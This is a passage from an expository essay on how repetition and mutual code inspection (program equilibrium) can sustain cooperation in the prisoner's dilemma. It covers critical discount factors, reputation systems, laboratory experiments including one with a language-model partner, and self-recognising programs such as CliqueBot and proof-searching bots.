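# Repetition versus mutual transparency as foundations for cooperation

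## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and two ways to change it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Economists and philosophers use the game to model price wars, arms races and trades in which either side could keep what it promised to hand over. Repeating the game, or making the players transparent to each other, could make cooperation the self-interested choice.

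Game theorists have worked out in detail two ways to change the one-shot prisoner's dilemma so that players have a reason to cooperate. The first is repetition. If the players will meet again, a player who defects now may face defection in later plays. The second is mutual transparency, or code inspection. Each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program receives the other's text before it acts, so a program that defects may face defection in the same play. Neither method requires the players to care about each other or alters the payoffs of a single play.

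### The game played once

Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. The table lists Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs have standard names. The temptation T is 3, the reward for mutual cooperation R is 2, the punishment for mutual defection P is 0, and the sucker's payoff S is −1. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

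If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because it saves the cost of cooperating and doesn't affect whether Row receives the 3. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs. Row doesn't need to know what Column wants or whether Column is rational. Even if Row is certain that Column will cooperate, Row still does better by defecting.

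Letting one player see the other's move before choosing does not produce cooperation either, so a remedy has to do more than make actions visible. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. With the payoffs above, the farmer who has already received help gets 2 if he returns it and 3 if he stays at home, so he stays at home. The other farmer foresees this and never offers help, because he would get −1 by helping and 0 by not helping.

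Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists two further arguments for defecting. The first is that defecting is more cautious, because it guarantees at least 0 here, while cooperating might yield −1. The second is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. In the table, either player can leave mutual cooperation and move from 2 to 3. If only one player cooperates, that player can move from −1 to 0 by defecting. A player who leaves mutual defection drops from 0 to −1, so neither has a reason to switch. Randomising adds no further equilibria, because raising the probability of cooperating always lowers a player's expected payoff.

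One benchmark for judging how much a change to the game achieves is a player's minmax value, the lowest payoff that the others can hold the player to when the player responds as well as possible. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row's best response is to defect, for an expected payoff of 3*q*. Column can lower this to 0, but no further, by always defecting. The minmax value is therefore 0 for each player, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. Defection is the harshest punishment in this game, which is not true of games in general.

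A pair of payoffs is feasible if some play of the game can produce it, counting averages when players randomise. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are

Row: 3*q* − *p*  Column: 3*p* − *q*

As *p* and *q* run from 0 to 1, these pairs fill a parallelogram whose corners are the payoffs in the four cells of the table. The pair (1, 1) is inside the parallelogram, and the players reach it when both cooperate half the time. The pair (3, 3) is outside because the players' payoffs always add up to 2(*p* + *q*), which is at most 4.

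A pair is individually rational if it gives each player at least the minmax value, here 0. The pair (−1, 3) is feasible but not individually rational, because Row can guarantee at least 0 by defecting. The pairs that are both feasible and individually rational form a smaller four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). Some of them are very unequal. At (8/3, 0), Column always cooperates, Row cooperates one time in three, and Column does no better than under mutual defection. The only point in this region that self-interested players can sustain in a single play is (0, 0).

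### Adding later rounds

In a repeated game, the same players repeatedly play the game in the table above, which is called the stage game. Both players move at the same time in each round, and each learns the other's move before the next round starts. A player's payoff is the total over all rounds, usually with a discount factor δ that gives each round less weight than the one before.

A strategy is now a complete plan, which fixes an action for the first round and an action after every possible history. With two rounds, a plan consists of an opening action and a reply to each of the four possible first-round outcomes. That makes five choices between two actions, or 32 strategies. With three rounds, there are 21 such choices and more than two million strategies. A player using grim trigger, one simple strategy, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

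Each player knows what happened in earlier rounds but can only guess at the other's plan. Row cannot make its action depend on Column's action in the same round, so if Column defects, Column collects the payoff of 3 before Row can respond. Only the prospect of what happens in later rounds can deter Column. This influence of expected later rounds on present conduct is called the "shadow of the future".

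If both players know which round is the last, that round is effectively a one-shot game, and they again have reason to defect. Most models therefore have no known last round. In the usual version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each round leads to another with a fixed probability. That probability can also be read as a discount on later payoffs, with little mathematical difference.

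### Letting programs read each other

Code inspection leaves the number of rounds at one and changes what the players choose. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each gains if the other opens up and would rather not do so in return, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. But they do not pick actions directly. In a program game, play goes as follows:

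1. Each player submits a program, without having seen the other's.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program as input.
3. Each program outputs an action, or a probability of cooperating.
4. The players carry out the two actions in parallel and receive the payoffs in the table, once.

A strategy in this game is a program. The shortest programs always cooperate or always defect, but a program can also base its choice on the other program's text, for instance by cooperating only if that text is identical to its own. Tennenholtz traces this possibility to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by changing only their own program.

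The players may know no more than in the ordinary game. Row writes a program without seeing Column's, just as Row would choose an action without seeing Column's. Only the programs have access to each other, and once they run, neither player can intervene.

Mutual transparency is a form of commitment as well as information. If Row could read Column's program, see that it was going to cooperate, and then choose an action freely, Row would defect and collect 3. Row can't do this in the program game because Row's choice ends with the submission of a program. To defect, Row has to submit a program that defects, and Column's program can respond to it.

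The dominance argument compares Row's two actions while holding Column's behaviour fixed, but in both program games and repeated games Column's behaviour can depend on Row's. In a program game, Column's program takes Row's program as input, so changing Row's program may change Column's action in the same play. In a repeated game, Column's action in the current round stays fixed, and Column can respond to a defection in the next round at the earliest.

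If each player's program runs the other's to predict its move, both may run forever, and the game then has no outcome. Tennenholtz prevents this by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt, while Howard limits computing time.

Having programs as players does not by itself allow code inspection. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The programs could recognise an individual opponent and remember earlier rounds against it, but they could not read its text. One entrant, J. Graaskamp, wrote a program that tried to recognise its twin, but it had to do so from the other program's first 56 moves. Howard imagined the reverse, a tournament in which the players wear masks, so that nobody can tell whether they have met before, but each receives the other's program and can recognise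 its type.

Repetition and code inspection add new equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both games. If Column plans to defect in every round, or Column's program defects whatever code it reads, Row can do no better than 0, which Row gets by defecting too.

### How the two ideas developed

Researchers have studied repetition since the dilemma was first devised. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. The equilibrium required both players to defect in every round, but they did not. John Nash commented on a draft of the report, which Flood published in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out that such play in a repeated game implies nothing about what would be rational in a single one. Nash also distinguished games of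 fixed length from games of indefinite length, and described grim trigger as an equilibrium strategy for the latter. In 1956 Thomas Schelling explained the economic idea in words, writing that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. Game theory had not yet advanced far enough for Schelling to prove this, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), and later work on repeated games supplied the proofs. The basic result, called the folk theorem because it has no clear author, is that repetition can turn any feasible and individually rational payoffs into equilibrium payoffs. It was widely known among game theorists by the end of the 1950s.

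The second idea took longer to make workable. It starts from the wish to say "I will cooperate if you will", which is harder to turn into a strategy than it looks. If both players resolve to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules, and nothing determines which occurs. If one resolves to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both rules. In 1971 Nigel Howard (a different Howard from the one with the masked players) avoided these problems by building a hierarchy of "metagames". At the bottom level, players choose actions. One level up, Column chooses a rule for responding to Row's action: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. At the next level, Row chooses a response to each of those four rules.

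At that level cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Suppose Column imitates Row, and Row cooperates if Column imitates and defects against the other three rules. Both then cooperate and get 2. If Column switches to always defecting, Row defects and Column gets 0. If Column switches to either of the other two rules, Column cooperates while Row defects, and Column gets −1. If Row switches to defecting against the imitator, Column defects too and Row gets 0. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks how players would agree on which level to play and who takes which role. It also asks why anyone should expect the other player to carry out a declared intention when that player would do better by ignoring it.

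Programs address the second question because a program's text determines what it does. R. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard, in 1988, independently showed that a program can recognise a copy of itself, and applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying games between players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. In a 1998 book, Ariel Rubinstein extended the construction to other two-player games. In 2004, Tennenholtz gave the solution concept its present name and proved a general theorem about the payoffs it allows, which he noted resembles the folk theorem for repeated games.

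In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) drew the boldest conclusion from this line of work, which is that with a rich enough supply of conditional commitment devices, "players do not have to resort to repetition" to escape conflicts like the prisoner's dilemma. Programs are one example of such a device, as are lawyers with known instructions and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Each device responds to the other player's device rather than to that device's action, which avoids the circularity that troubled Nigel Howard. The equilibria yield the same set of payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games, and players can still choose not to commit.

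Taken literally, the claim is that code inspection, or something like it, can do everything for cooperation that repetition does. Kalai and colleagues prove that suitable devices exist as mathematical objects, but they leave to later work which devices are natural in real life. They also raise, but do not settle, the question of what players can achieve when they can only partly observe each other's devices.

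## How repetition and reputation deter defection

Kalai and colleagues claim that players need not resort to repetition to cooperate. Comparing their approach with repetition requires measuring what repetition can do. Repetition deters defection only if players expect enough later rounds and care enough about them. Game theorists express this threshold as the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor δ at which a given strategy can sustain cooperation.

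### The critical discount factor

Suppose Column plays grim trigger, and Row is choosing between cooperating in every round and defecting in the first.

If Row always cooperates, so does Column, and Row gets R in every round. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, so Row's total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If Row defects in the first round, Row gets T once. Column then defects forever, and Row can do no better than defect too, for P in every later round. Row's total is

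T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the running example, this threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 0), or 1/3. Defecting gives Row 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round, for a total of 3 at any δ. At δ = 0.2, cooperating gives a total of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, so Row defects. At δ = 0.5, it gives 2 / 0.5 = 4, so Row cooperates.

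Row can't do better by waiting to defect. After any number of rounds of mutual cooperation, the rest of the game is the same as it was at the start, so if Row can't gain overall by defecting in round 1, defecting in round 10 won't help either.

The threat also has to be credible, meaning that Column would want to carry it out. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if each player's plan is a best response after every possible history, including histories that the plans would never produce. Grim trigger is subgame perfect if it requires a player to defect forever after a defection by either side, including the player's own, as in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005). Once anyone has defected, each player expects the other to defect in every round, so defecting is the best reply.

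The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, two construction firms bid for city contracts. Each earns 3 if both bid high and 1 if both bid low. If only one bids low, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Here δ is just the probability that the city will offer another contract, and its critical value is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 1/2.

The chance that the game continues and a player's impatience enter the formula in the same way because both shrink the expected value of the next round. Suppose Row values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now, and the game has a 0.5 chance of reaching that round. The next round then counts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of this one, the round after it for 0.45², and so on. Row would behave the same way if the game were certain to continue and Row valued each round at 0.45 of the one before. If Row is perfectly patient and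 δ is only the chance of continuing, the expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − δ). At the threshold of 1/3 that is 1.5 rounds, so a fairly short relationship is enough to deter defection in this game.

The deterrent effect of repetition depends on the chance of the game ending staying roughly constant. Rasmusen points out that a game that must end at some unknown time before a fixed date is different, because the longest possible future shrinks as the date approaches. Such a game behaves like one with a known last round.

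### When a defection goes unnoticed

The calculation so far assumes that Column responds in the very next round. Suppose instead that Column learns of a defection only after L rounds, perhaps because the benefits arrive late or because someone audits the players' conduct only occasionally. Row can then defect L times before Column responds, and collects

T(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + P(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ)

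Setting this against R / (1 − δ) gives the same condition as before, with δ^L in place of δ:

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the running example, δ^L must be at least 1/3. The last column of the table treats δ as a pure chance of continuing.

| Rounds before Column responds (L) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
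| 3 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6 |

Slow detection therefore has the same effect as impatience. Two players with a discount factor of δ = 0.5 can cooperate if each sees the other's moves at once, but not if that information takes two rounds to arrive.

### Tit for tat

Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so Row can now defect once and return to cooperating. Row gets 3, then −1 while Column retaliates, then 2 in every later round. Compared with steady cooperation, Row gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, so defecting once benefits Row only if 3δ < 1. The threshold for δ is again 1/3, but this match depends on the payoffs. In general, tit for tat sustains cooperation only if δ is at least (T − R) / (R − S) and at least (T − R) / (T − P).

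Unlike grim trigger, tit for tat allows cooperation to resume after a defection. Suppose δ = 0.5 and Row defects once by mistake. Under grim trigger, cooperation ends for good, and from that round on Row gets a total of 3 and Column gets −1. If Column plays tit for tat and Row accepts one round of retaliation, cooperation resumes, and the totals are 3.5 for Row and 1.5 for Column. Both do better than under grim trigger, but Row still gets less than the 4 it would have received by never defecting.

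The weakness of tit for tat is that Column may not want to retaliate. If both players use it, a single defection by Row leads them to take turns defecting forever, starting with Column, while the other cooperates. At δ = 0.5, this alternation is worth about 3.33 to Column from the round of retaliation onward, while overlooking the defection and continuing to cooperate is worth 4. In general, Column prefers to retaliate only if δ is at most 1/3, and Row refrains from defecting in the first place only if δ is at least 1/3. Tit for tat can therefore be subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3. Rasmusen reaches a similar conclusion for players who don't discount the future.

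### When partners change

Retaliation of either kind requires the same two players to meet again. Many people deal mostly with strangers, and someone they defect against but never see again can't retaliate. Other people have to punish the defector instead, which economists call community enforcement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that the threat of exclusion or punishment strongly supports cooperation in small groups, where members can observe each other accurately. Members of large groups have less information about each other's behavior.

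Players can cooperate with almost no information about each other. In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori studied players who meet at random, never learn who their partners are, and see only what happens in their own matches. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the group until it comes back to the player who started it. This works only if the group is small enough for its payoffs and discount factor, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey of theory and experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

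Defection takes time to spread because each defector can infect at most one other player per round, so the number of defectors at most doubles. A group of 14 needs at least four rounds to turn entirely to defection, and a group of 1,000 needs at least ten. Meanwhile, the original defector keeps meeting people who still cooperate. In the round after the first defection, the chance of meeting one is 2/3 in a group of four and 12/13 in a group of 14.

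Contagion is also fragile, because one mistake can ruin cooperation for everybody. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes two partial remedies from Glenn Ellison's 1994 work. The first is a forgiving trigger, in which everyone defects for a limited number of rounds after a defection and then resumes cooperating. The second is to randomise contagion, which can bring a group close to full cooperation if mistakes are rare relative to its size. Neither remedy works in a group so large that someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

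### What a record has to contain

Players can punish more precisely if they know something about a new partner's past. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) includes a folk theorem for this case. A community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a systematic rule updates the labels.

Biologists call a similar mechanism indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps those who have helped others. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 model, each player has a score that rises when the player helps someone and falls when the player refuses. Players help partners whose scores are high enough. Cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing a partner's score exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In the running example that ratio is 1/3, the same as the critical discount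 factor. A player gives up 1 to keep a good score, which brings a benefit of 3 whenever the next partner knows it.

A score of this kind is a first-order record, which contains what a player did but not to whom. It can't distinguish a justified punishment from an ordinary defection. Suppose players see only the last action of each new partner, and the custom is to defect against anyone who has just defected. Ann defects against Bob for no reason. Cara meets Ann next and defects against her, as the custom requires. Dan then meets Cara, sees only that she has just defected, and defects against her.

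Cara would have done better to break the custom. Punishing Ann saves her 1 but loses her the 3 that Dan would have given her a round later, so she prefers to cooperate with Ann if δ is above 1/3. But players care about their records only if δ is at least 1/3. Players patient enough to protect their records therefore have a reason not to punish, and if nobody punishes, a bad record does no harm. Tit for tat has the same flaw because it also treats retaliation as a new offence.

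The flaw can be removed only if the record also includes the standing of the player's partner. Friedman and Resnick do this by labeling each player as "in compliance" or not. A player who defects remains in compliance if the rules called for defection against that partner. Cara would keep her good standing, and Dan would cooperate with her. Dan needs to see only Cara's label, but whoever maintains the labels needs to know Ann's standing as well as Cara's action.

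The entries must also be honest, which isn't guaranteed when players write them. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to give negative feedback when a trade warranted it, apparently because users feared receiving it in return.

### Cheap new identities

A bad record does not deter players who can discard it, and on the internet people may need only a few keystrokes to take a new name. Friedman and Resnick model a large population in which newcomers replace a fraction α of the players after each round. Players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each sees the full history of the partner's current name.

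If names are permanent, nearly full cooperation is an equilibrium even when players occasionally make mistakes. Players can sustain it by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and have others cooperate with them as a newcomer. In the running example, that player gets 3 in every round instead of 2.

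The remedy is to treat newcomers badly, so that starting again under a new name lowers a player's payoff. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Their method shows how often they must do so in the running example. Let α be 0.1, and let established players defect against newcomers with probability *d*. A player who defects and then changes name gains 1 now and, with probability 0.9, is still in the game a round later as a newcomer. A newcomer meets an established player nine times in ten and then loses 3 with probability *d*. Otherwise the partner is another newcomer, and the player forgoes the saving of 1 that an established player would make with probability *d*. The expected loss from changing name is therefore 0.9 × (0.9 × 3*d* + 0.1 × *d*), or 2.52*d*. For this to be at least 1, established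 players must defect against about 40% of the newcomers they meet.

Most of those newcomers have done nothing wrong, so the practice wastes some of the gains from cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that this waste is unavoidable, because in a large population with a small but persistent rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than paying dues. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and the best achievable average is 1 − α / (2 − α), which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Over a player's whole stay, the loss is about half the value of one round of cooperation, which is a small share of the gains for someone who stays for years but a large share for someone who joins a forum briefly.

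Charging a fee for each new name would also deter renaming, but a fee high enough to restrain rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary issue each person only one certificate per community. Using blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, the intermediary can check who is applying and sign the new name without seeing it. Players who use such a name are anonymous but committed to a single reputation. Others can defect against anyone who arrives without a certificate.

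### Repeated play in the laboratory

Experimenters create the shadow of the future by letting chance decide after each round whether the game continues. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found only a modest effect. First-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the probability of continuing increased from 0.105 to 0.895. But each participant played against a preset strategy instead of another person, met each condition only once, and did not earn money in proportion to points.

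Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* corrected these faults in a larger experiment, run in 2001 and 2002. The 390 participants, all students in Los Angeles, played each other for money. They never met the same partner in two games, and they played up to ten games in each condition, so they could gain experience. A roll of a four-sided die decided whether each game continued. After the first three games, in which they were still learning, participants cooperated about 9% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 27% when the probability of continuing was 1/2, and 37% when it was 3/4.

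To test whether people cooperate more in longer games even without a threat of future retaliation, Dal Bó had other participants play games with a known length equal to the average length of the random ones. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated when the game might continue, compared with 11% when everyone knew it would not.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. The critical discount factor is 0.54 for the first (T = 100, R = 65, P = 35) and 0.45 for the second (T = 100, R = 75, P = 45). When the continuation probability was 1/2, which lies between these two values, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The formula correctly predicts the direction of this difference, but it doesn't explain why more than half of the rounds under the second set ended in mutual defection.

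For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. About two thirds of the choices come from experiments that one or both of them helped run, but they report that the main results also hold in other people's data. They use the pooled data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of Roth and Murnighan's game, whose payoffs are a rescaled version of the running example.

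| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh repeated game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ. With practice, they cooperate less when δ is far below the threshold of 1/3 and more when it is far above. At δ = 0.5, where cooperation is an equilibrium, about half still defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* likewise reports that cooperation declined to low levels wherever it could not be an equilibrium, in an experiment where each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games.

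A likely reason for the defections above the threshold is that the formula assumes Row knows that Column is playing grim trigger. Suppose Row instead thinks that Column is playing grim trigger with probability *p* and will otherwise always defect. Playing grim trigger gives Row 2 / (1 − δ) in the first case and −1 in the second, while always defecting gives 3 or 0. Grim trigger is the better choice if

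*p* ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ

At δ = 1/3, cooperating is worthwhile for Row only if Row is certain that Column will cooperate. The required probability falls to 1/2 at δ = 0.5 and to 6% at δ = 0.895. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when the required probability is 1/2 or less. By the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 56% in experiments where it was risk dominant and 16% in the rest. Even risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and cooperation was high only where the required probability was well below 1/2.

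Experience seems to affect cooperation partly through these expectations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation against a new partner if their previous partner had done so. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five.

The pooled evidence also suggests that people use the threats the theory relies on. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates of the strategies behind people's choices with plans participants wrote down in advance. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, and hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally.

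Community enforcement sustains less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Dal Bó reports that in an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with δ = 0.9, cooperation was 55% when partners stayed together and 6% when they changed every round. The groups had six or 14 people, small enough for contagion to have sustained cooperation, but it did not. Telling participants the average payoff in their new partner's previous match made a significant difference, but telling them the partner's last action did not. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more cooperation in anonymous groups of four, but their payoffs were so favourable to cooperation that many people would probably have cooperated even in a single play.

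In Camera and Casari's experiment, participants cooperated more when they could see who had done what than when they saw the same actions without names. With names visible, people facing a new partner in the second round cooperated 89% of the time if that partner had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62% if the partner had defected. With partners they had already met, the rates were 96% and 40%. People punished defection against others, but they reacted more strongly to defection against themselves.

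### Repeated play with an AI partner

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, asked whether people behave the same way when their partner is an AI system. They had 234 participants play seven repeated games each, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. The critical discount factor for these payoffs is 0.35, well below the continuation probability, so cooperation was an equilibrium. In three conditions, participants knew they were playing with GPT-5.2, a language model, and had either no communication with it, a chat before each game, or a chat before every round. In a fourth condition, they played with another person and chatted before every round.

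Without communication, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The model cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games in every condition, so the difference came from the human participants.

Such talk doesn't change the payoffs or the critical discount factor, but it can change what a player expects the partner to do. With these payoffs, grim trigger beats always defecting if the player thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the partner is also playing grim trigger. Without chat, many participants apparently thought the chance was lower. An estimated 40% of participants always defected without chat, compared with 2% when they chatted before each game. The comparison is imperfect because the participants without chat were students in Birmingham, while those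 who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster. However, Anwar and Georgalos consider the two groups comparable, and it is hard to attribute a gap of 35 points to location alone.

The human partners also came from the Birmingham group. When chat was available before every round, people cooperated about 8 points less with another person than with the AI, but this difference had faded by the last three games. Their strategies seemed to differ more. The most common strategy was tit for tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each at 40%. These estimates are shaky because the two strategies can be told apart only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up fewer than one in six rounds with the AI when chat was available.

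Promises proved more reliable than threats. In the games with the AI, players who said they would cooperate if the other did so followed through in 94% to 98% of cases. When chat was available before every round, players who had threatened to punish defection did so only half the time when their partner defected. These figures combine statements by the human and the AI, and the threat figure is based on 108 cases. The results are consistent with the earlier calculation for tit for tat, in which the injured player often does better by not retaliating.

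Reputation lets more people respond to a defection, but the response comes no earlier than it does under ordinary repetition. Both mechanisms depend on someone being able to respond later to past conduct. For this reason, Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know in advance when they will leave. A player in the running example who did know could take 3 instead of 2 just before leaving, and no later partner could respond.

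## How code inspection deters defection in a single play

Code inspection doesn't depend on a later round or a later partner, because the response to a defection comes in the same play.

### The identical-program test

The simplest program that works this way cooperates only with copies of itself. Later writers call it CliqueBot. Tennenholtz gives it to both players in a short form:

1. **IF P1 = P2.** The program compares the two submitted texts, character by character.
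2. **THEN DO (1, 0).** If they match, it cooperates with probability 1.
3. **ELSE DO (0, 1).** If they differ anywhere, it defects with probability 1.
4. **STOP.**

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program, the texts differ, so Column's program defects. Row then gets 0 if its own program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Row therefore gets at most 0 by deviating, compared with 2 for staying with CliqueBot.

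Under grim trigger, a deviator collects 3 before the zeros begin. CliqueBot takes away that first payoff. In the delay formula for repeated games, this is the case of L = 0, where Column responds after no rounds at all. Since δ⁰ = 1, the condition for cooperation becomes

1 ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which holds whenever R is at least P. The discount factor has dropped out, and so has the temptation T. If T were 300 instead of 3, grim trigger would need a δ of at least 0.993, or about 150 expected rounds. Two players with CliqueBot would cooperate as before, because a deviator never gets the 300.

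CliqueBot has to compare the other program's text with its own, but a program can't simply contain a copy of itself, since that copy would need to contain another, and so on. Tennenholtz's programming language solves this by giving each program access to its own text. Programmers can also write programs that reproduce their own text, known as quines. Howard's 1988 paper included a working example in BASIC, which printed "Same Program" when it received its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

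### How simultaneous moves can depend on each other

Although the two programs act in parallel, each can respond to the other because it conditions on the other's code, never on its action. Both programs' code exists before either runs, so neither has to wait for the other's output.

Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise an item for $500 but promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means what the competitor ends up charging, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each shop would have to charge $50 less than the other. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every advertisement to determine a selling price for each advertisement the competitor might place. The shops could meet this requirement by undercutting the competitor's *posted* price. Both would then post $500 and charge $450.

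The same rule produces cooperation in their example of a divorce settlement, where each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Either spouse may hire a lawyer, and lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other. Using the numbers from the running example, the wife's payoff depends on the two choices as follows.

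| Wife's choice | Husband hires a flexible lawyer | Husband hires a tough lawyer | Husband has no lawyer and cooperates | Husband has no lawyer and is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, cooperative | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for the wife than the alternatives, and it is better by 2 if her husband has hired one too. If she switches to a tough lawyer, his lawyer switches from cooperating to being aggressive. Nobody has to observe an action first, because his lawyer's instructions already cover every choice she could make. Only one of those instructions takes effect, but the others determine what she would get by choosing differently.

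### The trouble with comparing texts

CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from its own only by a comment that has no effect on what the program does, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. An extra space also makes it defect. Two players who both want to cooperate and both choose CliqueBot will get 0 each unless they have agreed on the wording. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to know in advance which ones to include.

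A loose test of the opponent's text can be worse than a strict one. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written would avoid both problems, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, give this as a reason to look for simpler ways to reason about programs. A player only needs to know whether the other program will cooperate, not whether it is equivalent to their own. A program can try to find this out by searching for a proof or by running the other program.

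### Searching for a proof of cooperation

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", takes the first approach. It goes through every string of up to *k* characters and checks whether any is a valid proof that the other program cooperates with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Barasz and colleagues call the version without a length limit FairBot.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. If DupocBot cooperates, it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program does. An opponent can therefore get 2, 0 or −1 against it but never 3. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by switching to another program.

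Two copies of the program cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is far from obvious, because each will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

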